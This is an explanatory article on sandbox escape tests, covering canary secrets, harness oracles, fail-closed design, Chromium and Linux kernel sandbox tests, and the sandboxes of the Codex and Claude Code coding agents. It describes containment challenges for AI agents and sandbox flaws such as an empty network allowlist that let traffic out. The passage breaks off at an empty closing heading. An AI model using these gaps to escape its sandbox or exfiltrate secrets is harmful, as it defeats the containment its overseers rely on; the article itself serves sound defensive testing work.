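# Sandbox escape test suites: hostile child processes, planted canary secrets and tests that pass without testing

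## What a sandbox escape test does

A sandbox escape test runs a hostile program inside a sandbox and checks whether anything forbidden gets out. A sandbox limits which files, processes and networks a program can reach. Web browsers run the code of web pages in sandboxes, and build tools use them to keep a compilation step from depending on undeclared files. Developers of coding agents (AI systems that write programs and run commands on someone's computer) use them so that an agent can work without asking permission at every step. Organisations that evaluate AI models also sandbox the models during tests.

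Ordinary tests of sandboxed software check whether the sandbox lets legitimate work run. Google's guide to its Sandbox2 library tells developers to run the sandboxed program with its usual arguments and input files and check that no violations occur. This catches a policy that is too strict, but a policy that allowed everything would also pass, so the test only partly supports the guide's claim that it makes sure the policy is correct. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder observed that mistakes which open an unwanted path of access go unnoticed in normal use, because normal users do not try forbidden paths. Their remedy was a small, simple design that people could inspect line by line. An escape test instead runs a program that deliberately tries forbidden paths.

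### What a sandbox enforces

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a typical sandbox that wraps the shell commands the agent runs. The operating system enforces the sandbox's limits regardless of what the agent decides to do. By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the project's working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user adds. It can read almost any file on the computer, including those that hold passwords and keys, unless the user blocks access to them. The same limits apply to every process the command starts. Otherwise, a program could get around a read restriction by having a helper process read the file and return its contents.

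A sandboxed command also has no direct route to the network. On Linux it runs in a separate network namespace, a private set of network interfaces with no link to the real ones. Its outgoing traffic, called egress, can leave only through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each requested hostname against a list of allowed domains. The list is empty until someone adds domains to it.

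Credentials such as access tokens and signing keys need their own rules, because a program that holds a valid token can do damage elsewhere without escaping the sandbox. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so users name the files and environment variables themselves. The sandbox can then block the file and remove the variable before each command runs, or it can give the command a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real value only in requests to approved hosts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a cloud version of Claude Code that keeps git credentials and signing keys out of the sandbox entirely. A proxy outside the sandbox attaches the token after checking what the request would do.

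Anthropic argues in the same post that file limits and network limits are of little use without each other. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out any SSH keys it can read, and an agent with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access. Saltzer and Schroeder called the combined aim confinement, which means letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release the data.

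Whether an action counts as an escape depends on the sandbox's policy. Claude Code's default settings, for example, allow a sandboxed command to read a secret left in an ordinary folder of the home directory, so reading it would not be an escape. A test writer therefore has to choose an action that the policy forbids.

### Why the configuration is not evidence

The research sandbox Janus clearly shows the separation between rules and enforcement. Rutgers University's *Application Sandboxing* describes how a user writes a policy file listing the file and network operations an application may perform. A monitor program reads the file and starts the application as a child process, and a module loaded into the operating system's kernel intercepts the application's requests. All the restraint comes from that interception, so reading the policy file alone shows only what its author intended.

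Kubernetes, a system for running containers (packaged programs) across many machines, provides a starker example. Administrators write network policies that state which groups of containers, or pods, may exchange traffic, but a policy has no effect unless a separate network plugin enforces it, according to the project's reference page, *Network Policies*. A default installation of minikube, the small version of Kubernetes that developers run on their own computers, does not support network policies, according to minikube's *Network Policy*, so a developer can write a correct policy there and every connection will still go through.

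Even a plugin that supports network policies can enforce them incorrectly. Kubernetes (2021) reported that its test suite had always included network policy tests, but that nobody ran them in continuous integration (automatic testing of each code change). The tests' output also didn't give an overall view of which pods could reach which. Contributors then built a tool that checks connectivity among a standard set of pods and displays the results, and they used it to find a bug in the OVN Kubernetes plugin.

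A sandbox can also be switched on in the settings but not running. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox relies on helper packages, and if a required one is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. Anthropic therefore offers a short check in which the user asks Claude to run a few probe commands, including one that tries to create a file in the home directory. Anthropic warns that commands the user types at Claude Code's own shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox, so a probe typed there usually does not test the sandbox.

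### A test with one canary

The simplest escape test needs two programs and one secret. The trusted program, called the harness, stays outside the jail, which is the sandbox under test as it is actually enforced. The harness starts the second program, a hostile child process, inside the jail. The child attempts one forbidden act, in this case reading a file that contains the secret. This secret, called the canary, is a unique string planted in the file, and finding it anywhere it should not be proves a breach.

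1. The harness draws a random string, say 128 bits written as 32 hexadecimal characters, and saves it in a file outside the jail, at a path that the policy forbids the child to read.
2. The harness runs the child once without the jail. The child must print the canary. This run is the positive control, the same attempt made where it should succeed. It proves that the file is there, that the child works and that the harness can recognise a breach.
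3. The harness starts the same child inside the jail and gives it the path of the file, but not the contents.
4. The child prints a line to report that it has started, tries to read the file, prints either the contents or the error that the operating system returned, and exits.
5. The harness collects everything the child printed, together with its exit status, the number that the operating system passes to the parent when a process ends. If the child is still running after a time limit, the harness kills it and records that.
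6. The harness applies its oracle, the rule by which it decides whether an escape happened.

A sound oracle for this test has four branches.

| What the harness observes | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The canary appears in the output | Fail: breach |
| No canary; the child reported its start, met a refusal and exited normally | Pass |
| No canary; the child started, but crashed or ran out of time before it reported a result | Fail: outcome unknown |
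| No canary; the child never reported its start | Fail: jail not tested |

Some jails kill a process that breaks a rule instead of returning an error. For those jails, the harness must accept only that kind of termination as a pass.

Finding the canary in the output is much stronger evidence than not finding it. A child that never obtained the string could print it only by guessing, with one chance in 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) per guess, so a canary in the output shows that the child obtained it, whatever else the child reports. A refusal, a crash, a misspelt path or a child that did nothing could all produce output without the canary, so the pass in the table also requires the child to report a refusal.

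The harness has to sit outside the jail because a hostile program might be able to change a verdict computed inside it. A 2025 ACM Queue column on sandboxing software libraries puts trusted code in a separate process for a similar reason. It assumes that malicious input can give an attacker control of everything inside the sandbox.

A harness that plants its own secret file can set the permissions so that the child reads it easily in the control run, without the jail. A refusal in the second run then points to the jail. A file already on the machine may not allow this comparison. On Linux, the built-in sandbox check in OpenParallax, a small project, tries to read /etc/shadow, the file of password hashes, and counts a permission error, or any other error consistent with enforcement, as "blocked". But only privileged accounts can read that file on an ordinary Linux system, so an unprivileged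 probe would get the same error with the jail switched off.

The canary must also be new for each run, including the control run. If the string is fixed, a copy that an earlier run left in a log or temporary directory could turn up in the output and look like a breach. An AI model that had read the test's source code could also output the string without opening the file. The UK AI Security Institute's *SandboxBench*, a set of containment challenges for AI agents, uses a different marker for each challenge in which the agent must write to the host machine. The scorer looks for that marker at the right path, so success in one challenge cannot count towards another. In the challenges about smuggling data out, the secret is a fixed string published in the documentation. When testers tell the attacker to fetch a canary, as in these challenges, they call it a flag.

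A sandbox escape test has to run in the real jail, with the same launcher, settings and operating system that people will rely on afterwards. Programmers often test software against a mock, a stand-in that returns prepared answers, because mocks are quick and run anywhere. A mock jail that returns "denied" can test how the surrounding program handles a denial, but it can't test whether the operating system would have issued one.

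The build tool Bazel has escape tests of this kind, without a random canary. One build rule tries to read the system's log directory by its absolute path. The developers chose that directory because it should exist on every Linux machine and is not included in the sandbox. Another rule in the same file appears twice, in effect as an escape attempt and its positive control. The first copy has a name that marks it as breaking, and the second has a name that marks it as working and a tag that makes it run outside the sandbox.

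A test of egress needs a listener as well as a secret. Red Hat's *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026) describes running the same coding agent in a lightweight virtual machine, behind a filter on outgoing traffic, and with both protections together. A simple web server outside the agent's sandbox logged every POST request (a web request that carries data) it received. The log recorded any data that reached the server, so nobody had to rely on the agent's own account. Red Hat calls this listener the canary, though most testers use the word for the planted secret. A fresh random string in the outgoing data also lets the harness tell its own child process's message from stray traffic.

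### Failing closed, in the jail and in the harness

Two of the verdicts in the table are failures even though no secret got out. They follow the rule of failing closed, which means denying access or reporting a test failure whenever something goes wrong or is in doubt. The opposite, failing open, means allowing access or reporting a pass in those cases.

The rule comes from one of the eight design principles in the 1975 paper: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Saltzer and Schroeder named this principle "fail-safe defaults" and credited it to E. Glaser, who had suggested it ten years earlier. The system denies access by default and identifies the conditions that permit it. They argued that a design mistake in a mechanism that grants explicit permission tends to keep out someone who should get in, which people notice quickly. If the mechanism lists exclusions instead,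 a mistake tends to admit someone who should stay out, and nobody may notice in normal use.

Smith's later review, *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, illustrates this principle with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot enter through and insiders may use only in an emergency. Smith renamed the principle "deny by default" in 2012, as Massacci recounts in a critique of it. Massacci argues that "fail-safe" assumes that denied access is a safe state. That assumption would be a poor one for equipment that keeps a patient alive, but it seems sound for most jails, because wrongly refusing a program only loses some work, while wrongly admitting one may let it steal a secret.

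MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines failing open as a design that responds to an error by falling back to a less secure state than other available options. Designers usually do this to "fail functional", that is, to keep things running and limit administration and support costs. MITRE notes that, at the least, this gives administrators a false sense of security. Claude Code fails open by default at startup, running commands without a sandbox if a needed package is missing. Administrators can use the `failIfUnavailable` setting to make it exit instead.

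One product can also fail closed in one case and open in another. When Claude Code cannot safely put a placeholder in a credential file, such as one larger than 8 MiB, it blocks the file. But if a user supplies a search pattern to find the secret in a file and the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code on Linux leaves the real file readable by default. Anthropic chose that default for credentials that may be legitimately absent, and recommends the stricter option where the pattern might miss a secret.

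A harness's result can mislead if the sandbox was never tested. Bazel's developers explain in a comment in one test script that sandboxed execution is the default, but that they request it by name so that the test explicitly fails on a machine where sandboxing is unavailable. Otherwise the build might run without a sandbox and the tester wouldn't know. OpenParallax has a third status, "skipped", for probes that do not apply. Its network probe is marked as skipped on Linux kernels older than 6.7, where the kernel's Landlock mechanism cannot restrict network access. The label is accurate, but anyone who counts skipped probes as passes will wrongly conclude that the network limit was tested.

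A harness that fails open produces silent passes, which are tests that report success without testing the jail. Suppose someone renames the child program and forgets to update the harness. The launcher finds nothing to run and exits with an error. The empty output contains no canary, so an oracle that looks only for the canary reports a pass every night, whether the jail is on or off.

A jail that fails closed can also make a test pass without testing anything. If a component is missing, the jail correctly refuses to start the child, so no secret gets out and an oracle that checks only for leaked secrets reports a pass. The tester still doesn't know whether the jail would have kept a running child away from the file. Silent passes have many other causes, such as a wrong path or an unrelated error that the harness misclassifies as a refusal.

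### Canaries as proof and canaries as alarms

Outside testing, security teams plant canaries in live systems as alarms. A canary token is a fake file, credential or database record that no legitimate user has reason to touch, and that sends an alert when somebody does. *Canarytokens.org*, the security company Thinkst's introduction to its free service, compares the mechanism to web bugs, which are transparent images placed in emails. Each image has a unique web address, and a request for that address shows that someone has opened the email. Thinkst extended this method to file reads, database queries and the running of programs. According to Krebs on Security (2023), the company argues that an alert about one telltale command on a server can let the owner catch a break-in within the first week.

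People planted decoys to catch intruders and copyists before the term "honeytoken" existed. According to Tracebit, a security vendor, Augusto Paes de Barros coined the term on a mailing list on 21 February 2003, Lance Spitzner wrote the idea up later that year, and Thinkst launched its honeytoken service in 2015. Spitzner's article for Symantec, *Honeytokens*, mentions map publishers who drew bogus towns and roads to catch copyists, and Cliff Stoll, who planted files to track a German hacker and told the story in *The Cuckoo's Egg*. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper includes a footnote with Hollingsworth's suggestion that designers secretly build in what look like exploitable errors and monitor them for early warning when somebody tries to use them.

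A canary token has to look genuine and be placed where an intruder would search, and a curious employee can set it off by opening the wrong file. The canary in an escape test needs no disguise, because the harness also supplies the intruder and gives it the canary's location. A year without an alert from a canary token may mean that nobody broke in, or that an intruder didn't touch the token. In an escape test, the lack of an alert after a recorded attempt is evidence that the jail refused that one act.

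## Chromium and the Linux kernel: child processes that report how they were stopped

Some sandbox test suites plant no secret. The child process attempts a forbidden operation, and its exit code or the way it dies shows how the operating system responded. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, tests its sandboxes this way, and Linux developers use similar tests for two of the kernel's sandboxing mechanisms. With no canary to look for, the harness has to distinguish a refusal from every other kind of failure.

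### How Chromium runs one attempt on Windows

Chromium's Windows test program contains both the harness and the child. The parent copy runs outside the jail and starts a second copy of the same executable inside it, passing along a command such as an instruction to open a certain file. Chromium (2012) carries out each attempt in these steps:

1. The parent sets up a sandbox policy. By default it chooses the "lockdown" level both for the job (a Windows object that limits a group of processes) and for the token (the record of what a process may access).
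2. The parent asks the sandbox's own launching code to create the child under that policy. If the launch fails, the result is "failed to run test".
3. The parent checks that the new process has not yet used any processor time, and then lets it run.
4. The child starts with a less restricted token and looks up the command in its own executable. If no command of that name exists, it exits with "failed to execute command".
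5. The child gives up the first token for the lockdown token, runs the command and exits with the command's result as its exit code.
6. The parent reads the exit code. If the child runs past the time limit, the parent kills it and records "timed out".

The child can therefore end in many ways that involve no breach, and only one of them is the refusal that most of the escape tests require. The main result codes in Chromium's header file are these:

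| Result code | What it means | Verdict when the test requires "denied" |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | The operation went through | Fail: breach |
| Denied | The operating system refused access | Pass |
| Not found | The file or other object did not exist | Fail: nothing to protect |
| Failed to run test | The parent could not start the child or read its result | Fail: jail not tested |
| Failed to execute command | The child could not reach the point of making the attempt | Fail: jail not tested |
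| Timed out | The child did not finish | Fail: outcome unknown |
| Failed setup | The sandbox was not configured before the test | Fail: jail not tested |

A single code for "no access" would make a wrong path, a broken launcher or a hung child look like a refusal. Separate codes also help a developer find the fault. If someone renames a command and forgets to update the test, the test fails on its next run with "failed to execute command".

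The codes are large numbers that an ordinary program is unlikely to return by accident. "Denied" is 0x65B10001, or 1,706,098,689 in decimal. One of its bits marks it as an application-defined code, and others mark it as information, not an error. "Timed out" and the various failures are marked as errors. A helper function in the header checks whether a number lies in the suite's range, but that range also includes 0xC0000005, the code Windows gives when a program crashes on an invalid memory access. The escape tests don't depend on this check, because they compare the result with one exact code.

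### What the validation suite attempts

Chromium's validation suite first checks its own test setup. The parent sends the command "ping" to a child and requires a special "ping OK" code in return. This proves that the parent can launch a child and read its answer, but not that lockdown works, because the child answers before it gives up its first token.

The file test then makes nine attempts, each in a new child. The targets include the system drive, the Program Files folder, the user's application data and a single mouse-cursor file, and each attempt must return "denied". Before the first attempt, the test checks that the relevant disks support access control lists, the per-file permissions Windows uses to decide whether to refuse access. According to a comment in the code, the test should not be run on file systems without these permissions, such as FAT. The check is an assertion, however,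 so on a FAT disk the test fails instead of being skipped.

Other tests try to open registry keys, reach the user's desktop, or take control of another process. To test control of another process, the suite requests ten permissions one at a time, including the rights to read the process's memory and to start a thread in it. A single request for all ten would be weaker evidence, because Windows could refuse it over one permission but still grant the others separately.

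The memory tests include a positive control. A child tries to allocate 256 MiB under a limit of the same size, and the parent requires the specific code for exceeding the memory limit. A second child makes the same allocation without the limit and must succeed. Without the second run, a failure caused by a machine short of memory might look like enforcement of the limit.

A bug in Windows would make the suite's test of access to other programs' windows fail on certain Windows 10 builds, so the developers skip it there and print the reason.

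### When "denied" does not prove that the file exists

Two short tests in Chromium (2011) show why a separate "not found" code is not enough to catch a wrong path. In both, the child asks for a file that does not exist. In the first, the policy allows access to system files that match a pattern, and the requested file matches it, so the result must be "not found". In the second, no rule allows access, and the result must be "denied".

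The second requirement stops a locked-down program from working out which programs a computer has installed, which it could do if it received "not found" for missing files and "denied" for real ones. But the requirement also makes tests harder to trust. If a developer misspells a forbidden path, the test will probably still get "denied" and pass without having tried to open a real file.

A control run solves this problem. Chromium's developers can have the child run its command before lockdown, the point at which it gives up the less restricted token. In one test, the child tries to open the Windows calculator, `calc.exe`, after lockdown and must get "denied". The parent then repeats the command at the earlier stage, where the result must be "succeeded". If the file name were wrong, the second run would return "not found" and the test would fail. The nine attempts in the validation suite's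 file test have no control run.

### Tests that blur the codes

Each command has to translate Windows errors into the suite's codes, and Chromium's developers have done this more carefully in some commands than in others. Chromium's test of restricted tokens returns "denied" only for Windows' access-denied error, and it uses numbered error codes to show which step failed. In Mozilla's copy of the code, a command that tries to create a named pipe (a channel between processes) returns "denied" after any failure.

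Several commands fall between these two. Chromium's process-creation test counts three errors as "denied": access denied, file not found and not enough quota. A developer also changed a test of Chromium's rules for events, which Windows programs use to signal each other, so that it counts "file not found" as "denied". This can be reasonable, because a jail that hides an object can cause the same error as an object that doesn't exist, and a limit on the number of processes can cause a quota error. But these commands would also count the error from a misspelt name as a refusal, so they need a control run more than the strict commands do.

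Windows versions do not always return the same error when they refuse access. In *Fix sbox_validation_tests for Server 2012R2*, drbasic explained that the validation tests failed on that edition because Windows returned error 1285 where the test required the access-denied error. The old code treated any other error as a successful access, so the test falsely reported a breach. Chromium changed one line so that only a real success counts as access at that step. The new rule works on more versions of Windows, but an unrelated error at that step can now be mistaken for a refusal, allowing the test to pass without showing that the sandbox blocked access.

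File permissions can cause the same confusion. Chromium's *[Windows] Fix and remove sandbox tests* reduced the access that some tests requested, because a request for every kind of access could fail depending on the permissions of the temporary directory. Such a failure would wrongly fail a test that requires success, and it could let a test that requires "denied" pass even if the sandbox blocked nothing. The change also removed tests that had checked the behaviour of Windows rather than that of the sandbox.

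### Death tests on Linux

A Linux sandbox may kill a child process that breaks a rule before it can return an exit code. Chromium handles this with death tests, in which the child must die in a way the developer has specified. Debian's copy of the Chromium header that defines these tests, *unit_tests.h*, has three ready-made checks, which let the parent look for a piece of text in the child's output, a particular exit code, or the signal that killed the child.

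The text is usually the best evidence of the three. A child can crash because of an ordinary programming mistake, and a harness that accepted any termination would count that crash as enforcement. A message that only the sandbox's code prints links the termination to the rule under test.

That tie is weaker in Chromium's official release builds, which drop the messages that internal checks otherwise print when they stop a program. If the expected text is missing, Chromium's harness therefore looks for a report that the process received signal 6 (abort) or signal 4 (illegal instruction). Many unrelated faults end in one of these signals, so a death test that passes in an official build can be weaker evidence than the same test passing in a developer's build.

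The death checks have also had bugs. Chromium's macro for "death by signal" once called the function that checks exit codes, so a test meant to confirm that signal 9 had killed the child would instead have checked for a normal exit with code 9. Chromium's developers later corrected the function name. Chromium (2014) includes small tests of the macros themselves. In one, the child simply exits with code 100, and the check must recognise that code. Such a test doesn't involve a sandbox, but it can expose a broken check before anyone relies on it.

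### Landlock and seccomp

Landlock lets a Linux process restrict its own access to files and the network, and any process it starts afterwards inherits those restrictions. The kernel source tree contains both Landlock and its tests. In OpenBMC's copy, the set-up code for the file tests creates a small tree of directories and files, and clean-up code removes it after each test. A helper function tries to open a file, and the test compares the return value with the expected one.

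Linux returns an error number when an operation fails. Error 13 (EACCES) means "permission denied", and error 2 (ENOENT) means "no such file". If the path is wrong, a test that requires error 13 will fail, but one that accepts any error will pass.

The patch that added these tests had already gone through more than 25 versions, and its change notes, archived by Openwall (2021), show how small details of a harness can affect a verdict. In the tests of ptrace, the Linux interface for inspecting another process, the developers made the harness confirm that a child had exited normally before reading its exit code. This matters because, on Linux, reading the exit code of a child killed by a signal usually gives 0, the number for success. The developers also changed all the clean-up code to use checks that record a failure and carry on, so that one failed deletion does not leave the rest of the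 test files behind.

The notes also record that some of the ptrace tests hung on kernels without Landlock until the developers fixed them. A hang is at least visible, but it holds up every later test. The kernel's test framework has a separate "skip" result for tests that cannot run on a given machine. OpenBMC's change history includes an example from June 2023, when Salaün, Landlock's main developer, added five tests for hostfs, a file system that exists only in a version of Linux that runs as an ordinary program. These tests are skipped when the directory they run from is unsuitable.

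Seccomp, the other mechanism, filters system calls, which are a program's requests to the kernel. A filter can allow a call, make it fail with an error number chosen by the filter's author, or kill the process. If the filter returns a number that the call would never normally produce, a test writer can be nearly certain that the filter refused the call. When seccomp stops a program with a signal, it sends SIGSYS, and the seccomp tests by Chromium OS (2012) start by loading definitions for the details that accompany that signal.

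The kernel's tests can also misreport skips. In May 2025 a developer fixed two seccomp tests that were reported as failures on 32-bit Arm processors when they should have been skipped. The clean-up code marked a test as failed whenever a helper process returned anything other than 0. A false failure wastes a developer's time, but a skip that looks like a pass can go unnoticed because nobody has a reason to investigate it.

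### One attempt in both styles

In one of Chromium's Windows tests, a child process tries to read `calc.exe`, which its policy forbids. The parent adds a rule that would allow access only if `calc.exe` were a directory, so the rule does not cover the real file. The child enters lockdown, tries to open the file for reading, receives an access-denied error and exits with "denied". The parent then runs the command again, this time before the child enters lockdown, and the child must exit with "succeeded".

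On Linux, a test writer could make the same attempt with Landlock. The set-up code creates two directories with one file in each, and the test opens both files to confirm that they are readable. The process then restricts itself to the first directory. Opening the file in the second directory must now fail with error 13, while opening the file in the first must still succeed. Faults would show up differently in the two tests:

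| Situation | Windows test with result codes | Linux test with error numbers |
|---|---|---|
| The jail works | "Denied" after lockdown, "succeeded" before: pass | Error 13 for the forbidden file, success for the allowed one: pass |
| The jail allows the forbidden read | "Succeeded" after lockdown: fail | Success for the forbidden file: fail |
| The forbidden file is missing | "Denied" after lockdown, "not found" before: fail | Error 2: fail |
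| The jail refuses every file | "Denied" after lockdown, "succeeded" before: pass | Error 13 for the allowed file: fail |
| The jail cannot start | "Failed to run test": fail | The request for restrictions returns an error: fail, or skip if the kernel lacks Landlock |

The missing file is detected sooner on Linux because Landlock does not hide whether a file exists. The Windows control run takes place before lockdown, so it cannot reveal that lockdown is too strict, as the fourth row shows. Chromium covers that case with a separate test, in which a rule grants full access to `calc.exe` and the child must be able to open it after lockdown.

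Seccomp would be a poor fit for this attempt. Its filter can check the system call's number and raw arguments, but it cannot follow a pointer to read the file's name. A seccomp test could therefore forbid opening files altogether, but could not single out this one.

### Tests of permitted work, and what each kind misses

The tests that Google recommends for Sandbox2 check instead that the legitimate program still runs, and they can be as simple as a shell script. If an update makes the program use a new system call that the policy forbids, the sandbox reports a violation and the developers find out before their users do. These tests also use the program's production policy, which is an advantage over tests that define their own.

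Tests of permitted actions miss rules that are too generous, however. A suite that tests only forbidden actions would pass even if the sandbox let no useful program run. One of Chromium's file tests checks for both problems with a single temporary file. Before lockdown, the child must be able to write to the file. After lockdown, it must be able to read the file but not write to it. The earlier write confirms that the sandbox caused the refusal, not the file's own permissions.

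Even a test that covers both sides may use a different policy from the one that protects users. Chromium's tests run the real sandbox code, but each test builds its own rules, so the tests could miss a mistake in the rules that Chrome gives one of its processes. In addition, the tests often applied one policy object to several processes, while Chrome uses each object for only one. Gough (2022) noted this difference in *Prevent sandbox::TestRunner from reusing Policy*, which made the tests follow Chrome's practice.

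Both kinds of test also miss whatever their writers did not think to try. Salaün (2020) reported that the Landlock tests ran 94.1% of the lines in Landlock's kernel code, and that the rest dealt only with internal kernel errors, such as a failure to allocate memory, and with race conditions, in which the result depends on the exact timing of two operations. That coverage is high, but a line can run correctly in every test and still mishandle a combination of requests that no test makes. Race conditions are a particular concern because ordinary tests rarely trigger them, while an attacker may be able to try the same timing thousands of times.

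Most of these suites rely on the child to report its result accurately. A Chromium child that opened a forbidden file and then exited with "denied" would pass. This is a reasonable risk when the same developers write the child and the harness, although the loose error translations show that a child can misreport by mistake. Self-reports are a poor basis for judging a program whose behaviour the testers do not control, so the harness then needs a canary or a log kept outside the jail.

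## The sandboxes of Codex and Claude Code: what their tests check and which defects got through

OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are coding agents that run shell commands written by a model, often before anyone has read them. Permission prompts offer limited protection. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), users approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's prompts and paid less attention the more prompts they saw. Much of the protection therefore has to come from the sandbox. OpenAI publishes its tests of Codex's Linux sandbox, but in the May 2025 version, three of the seven network tests would normally pass with the sandbox switched off.

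### The two jails

On macOS, Codex and Claude Code both use Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox. On Linux, Claude Code uses bubblewrap, a small program that starts a command with its own restricted view of files, processes and the network. Anthropic has published Claude Code's sandboxing layer as a separate package, sandbox-runtime, which other developers can build into their own tools. The package's Windows version is still in alpha, according to *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, a guide from Grida, a separate software project.

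OpenAI replaced the main part of Codex's Linux jail in March 2026, when Bubblewrap became the default. In November 2025 the jail still used Landlock to limit file access and seccomp to limit network access (Willison, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, 2025). According to the OpenAI developer viyatb-oai in *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026), the jail now makes the whole file system read-only, then restores write access to permitted folders. It makes a few places inside those folders read-only again, including `.git`, which holds a project's history, and `.codex`, which holds Codex's own files for the project. Unless the policy allows network access, the command also gets a separate network namespace and a seccomp filter.

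### What the file tests require

After OpenAI's May 2025 change, *fix: overhaul how we spawn commands under seccomp/landlock on Linux*, a single file held the tests of the Linux jail. The tests call the function that Codex uses for the model's commands, and they start the real launcher, so they test the jail and not a mock. The launcher restricts itself and then replaces itself with the command, which inherits the restrictions.

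Five of the twelve tests deal with files and time limits. Three of these check that permitted actions succeed: listing a system folder, writing to `/dev/null` (a device that discards everything written to it) and writing to a folder that the policy makes writable. One checks that Codex stops a command that runs too long. Only one attempts something forbidden, a write to a temporary file outside the writable folders.

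The forbidden-write test is marked as one that should panic, which in Rust, the language of the tests, means stop with an error. The mark doesn't specify an error, so any panic counts as a pass. The test panics if the command exits with a code other than 0, but also if the launcher fails or the command takes longer than 200 milliseconds. OpenAI's developers had seen two neighbouring tests time out on GitHub's machines and raised the limits for those two to one second. They left the limit for the forbidden write at 200 milliseconds, so on a slow machine the test could pass before the child had tried to write anything.

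The harness never checks the temporary file afterwards. It could put a known string in the file, have the child try to overwrite it with a random marker, and then read the file from outside the jail. The permitted-write test is a partial control, because it confirms that the same kind of shell command works when the policy allows it.

In January 2026, OpenAI's *fix: fallback to Landlock-only when user namespaces unavailable* added a test with a much stricter rule. A command inside the sandbox reads a kernel flag that stops a program from gaining extra privileges, and the harness requires the exact value 1, so the test fails if the program is missing, the launcher is broken or the output is empty. But the test covers only one flag, and the command attempts nothing that the sandbox should block. The strict rule also caused some false alarms, because the command sometimes ran past its short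 time limit in OpenAI's automatic test runs. OpenAI's *linux sandbox* (2026) records a change that gave it more time.

### Seven network probes with one pass rule

Each of the seven network tests runs a common tool inside the sandbox and passes the result to a shared function. That function treats exit code 0 as a breach and every other exit code as a block. If the command runs for more than two seconds, the test fails. According to a comment in the code, the developers accept a missing program "silently" as a skip, so that the suite passes on machines with few tools installed. The function has no separate result for a skip, so a test whose program is missing counts as a pass. OpenAI's January 2026 change to the same file did not change this behavior.

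In the 2025 version, the launcher panics both when it cannot apply the restrictions and when it cannot find the program, so the exit code is the same in both cases. Only the error message differs, and the shared function prints that message without checking it.

Some probes reveal little even when every tool is installed. The table is for a machine that has a working internet connection, runs no web server and has no jail.

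| Probe | Likely result with no jail | Would the test notice? |
|---|---|---|
| `curl` to OpenAI's website | Exit code 0, even if the site returns an error page | Yes |
| `getent`, looking up OpenAI's address | Exit code 0 | Yes |
| `wget` to OpenAI's website | Exit code 0, or an error code if the site returns an error page | Usually |
| `ping` to a public address | Exit code 0 if the machine and network allow pings | Sometimes |
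| `nc` to port 80 on the same machine | Error, because nothing is listening | No |
| The shell's own network feature, to the same port | Error, because nothing is listening | No |
| `ssh` to GitHub | Error, because GitHub does not offer shell sessions | No |

A listener on the local port would fix two of the last three tests, and the `ssh` test needs a server that the testers control. If the machine has no internet connection, the first four probes can also fail quickly, and the whole group would pass even without a sandbox.

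In *feat: add debug landlock subcommand*, Bolin, an OpenAI engineer, ran a control by hand. Fetching Google's home page with `curl` worked in an ordinary container, and the same command then failed in the jail. The control shows that the container had a connection and that `curl` was installed. But the error in the jail was about a helper thread that `curl` starts to look up hostnames, so `curl` had probably stopped before it tried to connect. The run therefore showed that the jail disables `curl`, which is a weaker result than a refused connection.

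Codex itself distinguishes a missing program from a sandbox refusal. In another of its tests, which appears in FreeBSD's patch for Codex, the harness runs a made-up command and expects no sandbox error. An agent needs that distinction to correct a misspelt command name, and the network tests could use it too. The sandboxing tool landstrip has separate codes for a refused file operation, a refused connection and a program that never started. In a test for boxlite, another sandbox, the child must print a given phrase and list a folder before the harness checks that the network interface is absent. This proves that the child can run, although the test looks for only one interface name.

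### Machines on which the tests check nothing

The Linux test file compiles only on Linux. On any other system the suite "runs 0 tests", as OpenAI noted in February 2026, and Rust's test runner reports zero tests as a success. In an April change, viyatb-oai hardened some helper processes of the Linux network proxy and listed a run of the Linux sandbox suite as verification. According to the same note, the computer was a Mac. If the suite still ran no tests there, that run provided no evidence that the change worked, although OpenAI's automatic runs on Linux could still have caught a fault.

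Some Linux machines cannot enforce the jail either, because of an old kernel or the settings of a container. OpenAI's *fix: flaky landlock* makes one group of tests run a tiny command in the production jail first and skip the rest if enforcement is unavailable. This is more reliable than guessing from the kernel's version number. But a bug that broke the jail on every machine could also make the tiny command fail, and the tests would then skip instead of reporting the bug. OpenAI could avoid this by naming a few machines on which a skip counts as a failure. A Red Hat team that tests networking for virtual machines wants to go further. The stated goal of its *Network: No programmatic skips* is for tests to fail whenever the cluster lacks the hardware or configuration they need.

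Passing tests on one operating system is weak evidence that a sandbox works on another. When Bazel's developers wrote real network tests for their sandbox, they found that Linux and macOS treated connections to the local machine differently. They noted in Bazel's *Add comprehensive testing for network sandboxing* (2019) that, judging by the code, the difference should not exist.

### Two security advisories from 2025

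The first public advisory, CVE-2025-66479, concerns sandbox-runtime. According to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*, the package did not properly enforce its network limits if the policy listed no allowed domains. A user would expect an empty list to be the strictest setting, but it could let a program connect to servers outside the sandbox. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 0.0.16. The advisory credits an outside developer with the report and mentions no new test.

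A test with an empty list of allowed domains would have caught this flaw. In that test, the child process tries to send a canary to a listener outside the sandbox, and the test fails if the canary arrives. A suite whose policies always allow at least one domain would miss the flaw, however many forbidden domains the child tried. Test writers often start from a realistic policy, so they have to add the empty one deliberately.

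The second advisory, CVE-2025-59532, concerns which folders Codex lets a command write to. The model can choose the folder a command starts in, and Codex could mistake that folder for the user's workspace and open it for writing. The code from May 2025 shows how such a mistake can arise. The Linux launcher received one folder and used it both as the command's starting point and to work out where the command could write.

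To catch this, a test has to use two folders. The harness opens the first as the workspace, starts the child in the second and has it try to create a file there, then checks the second folder from outside. By January 2026 Codex's launcher received the two folders as separate values, which made such a test easy to write. But the main helper in the Linux test file still set both values to the same folder, so the tests that used it could not detect whether the launcher used one in place of the other.

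### Later defects in Codex

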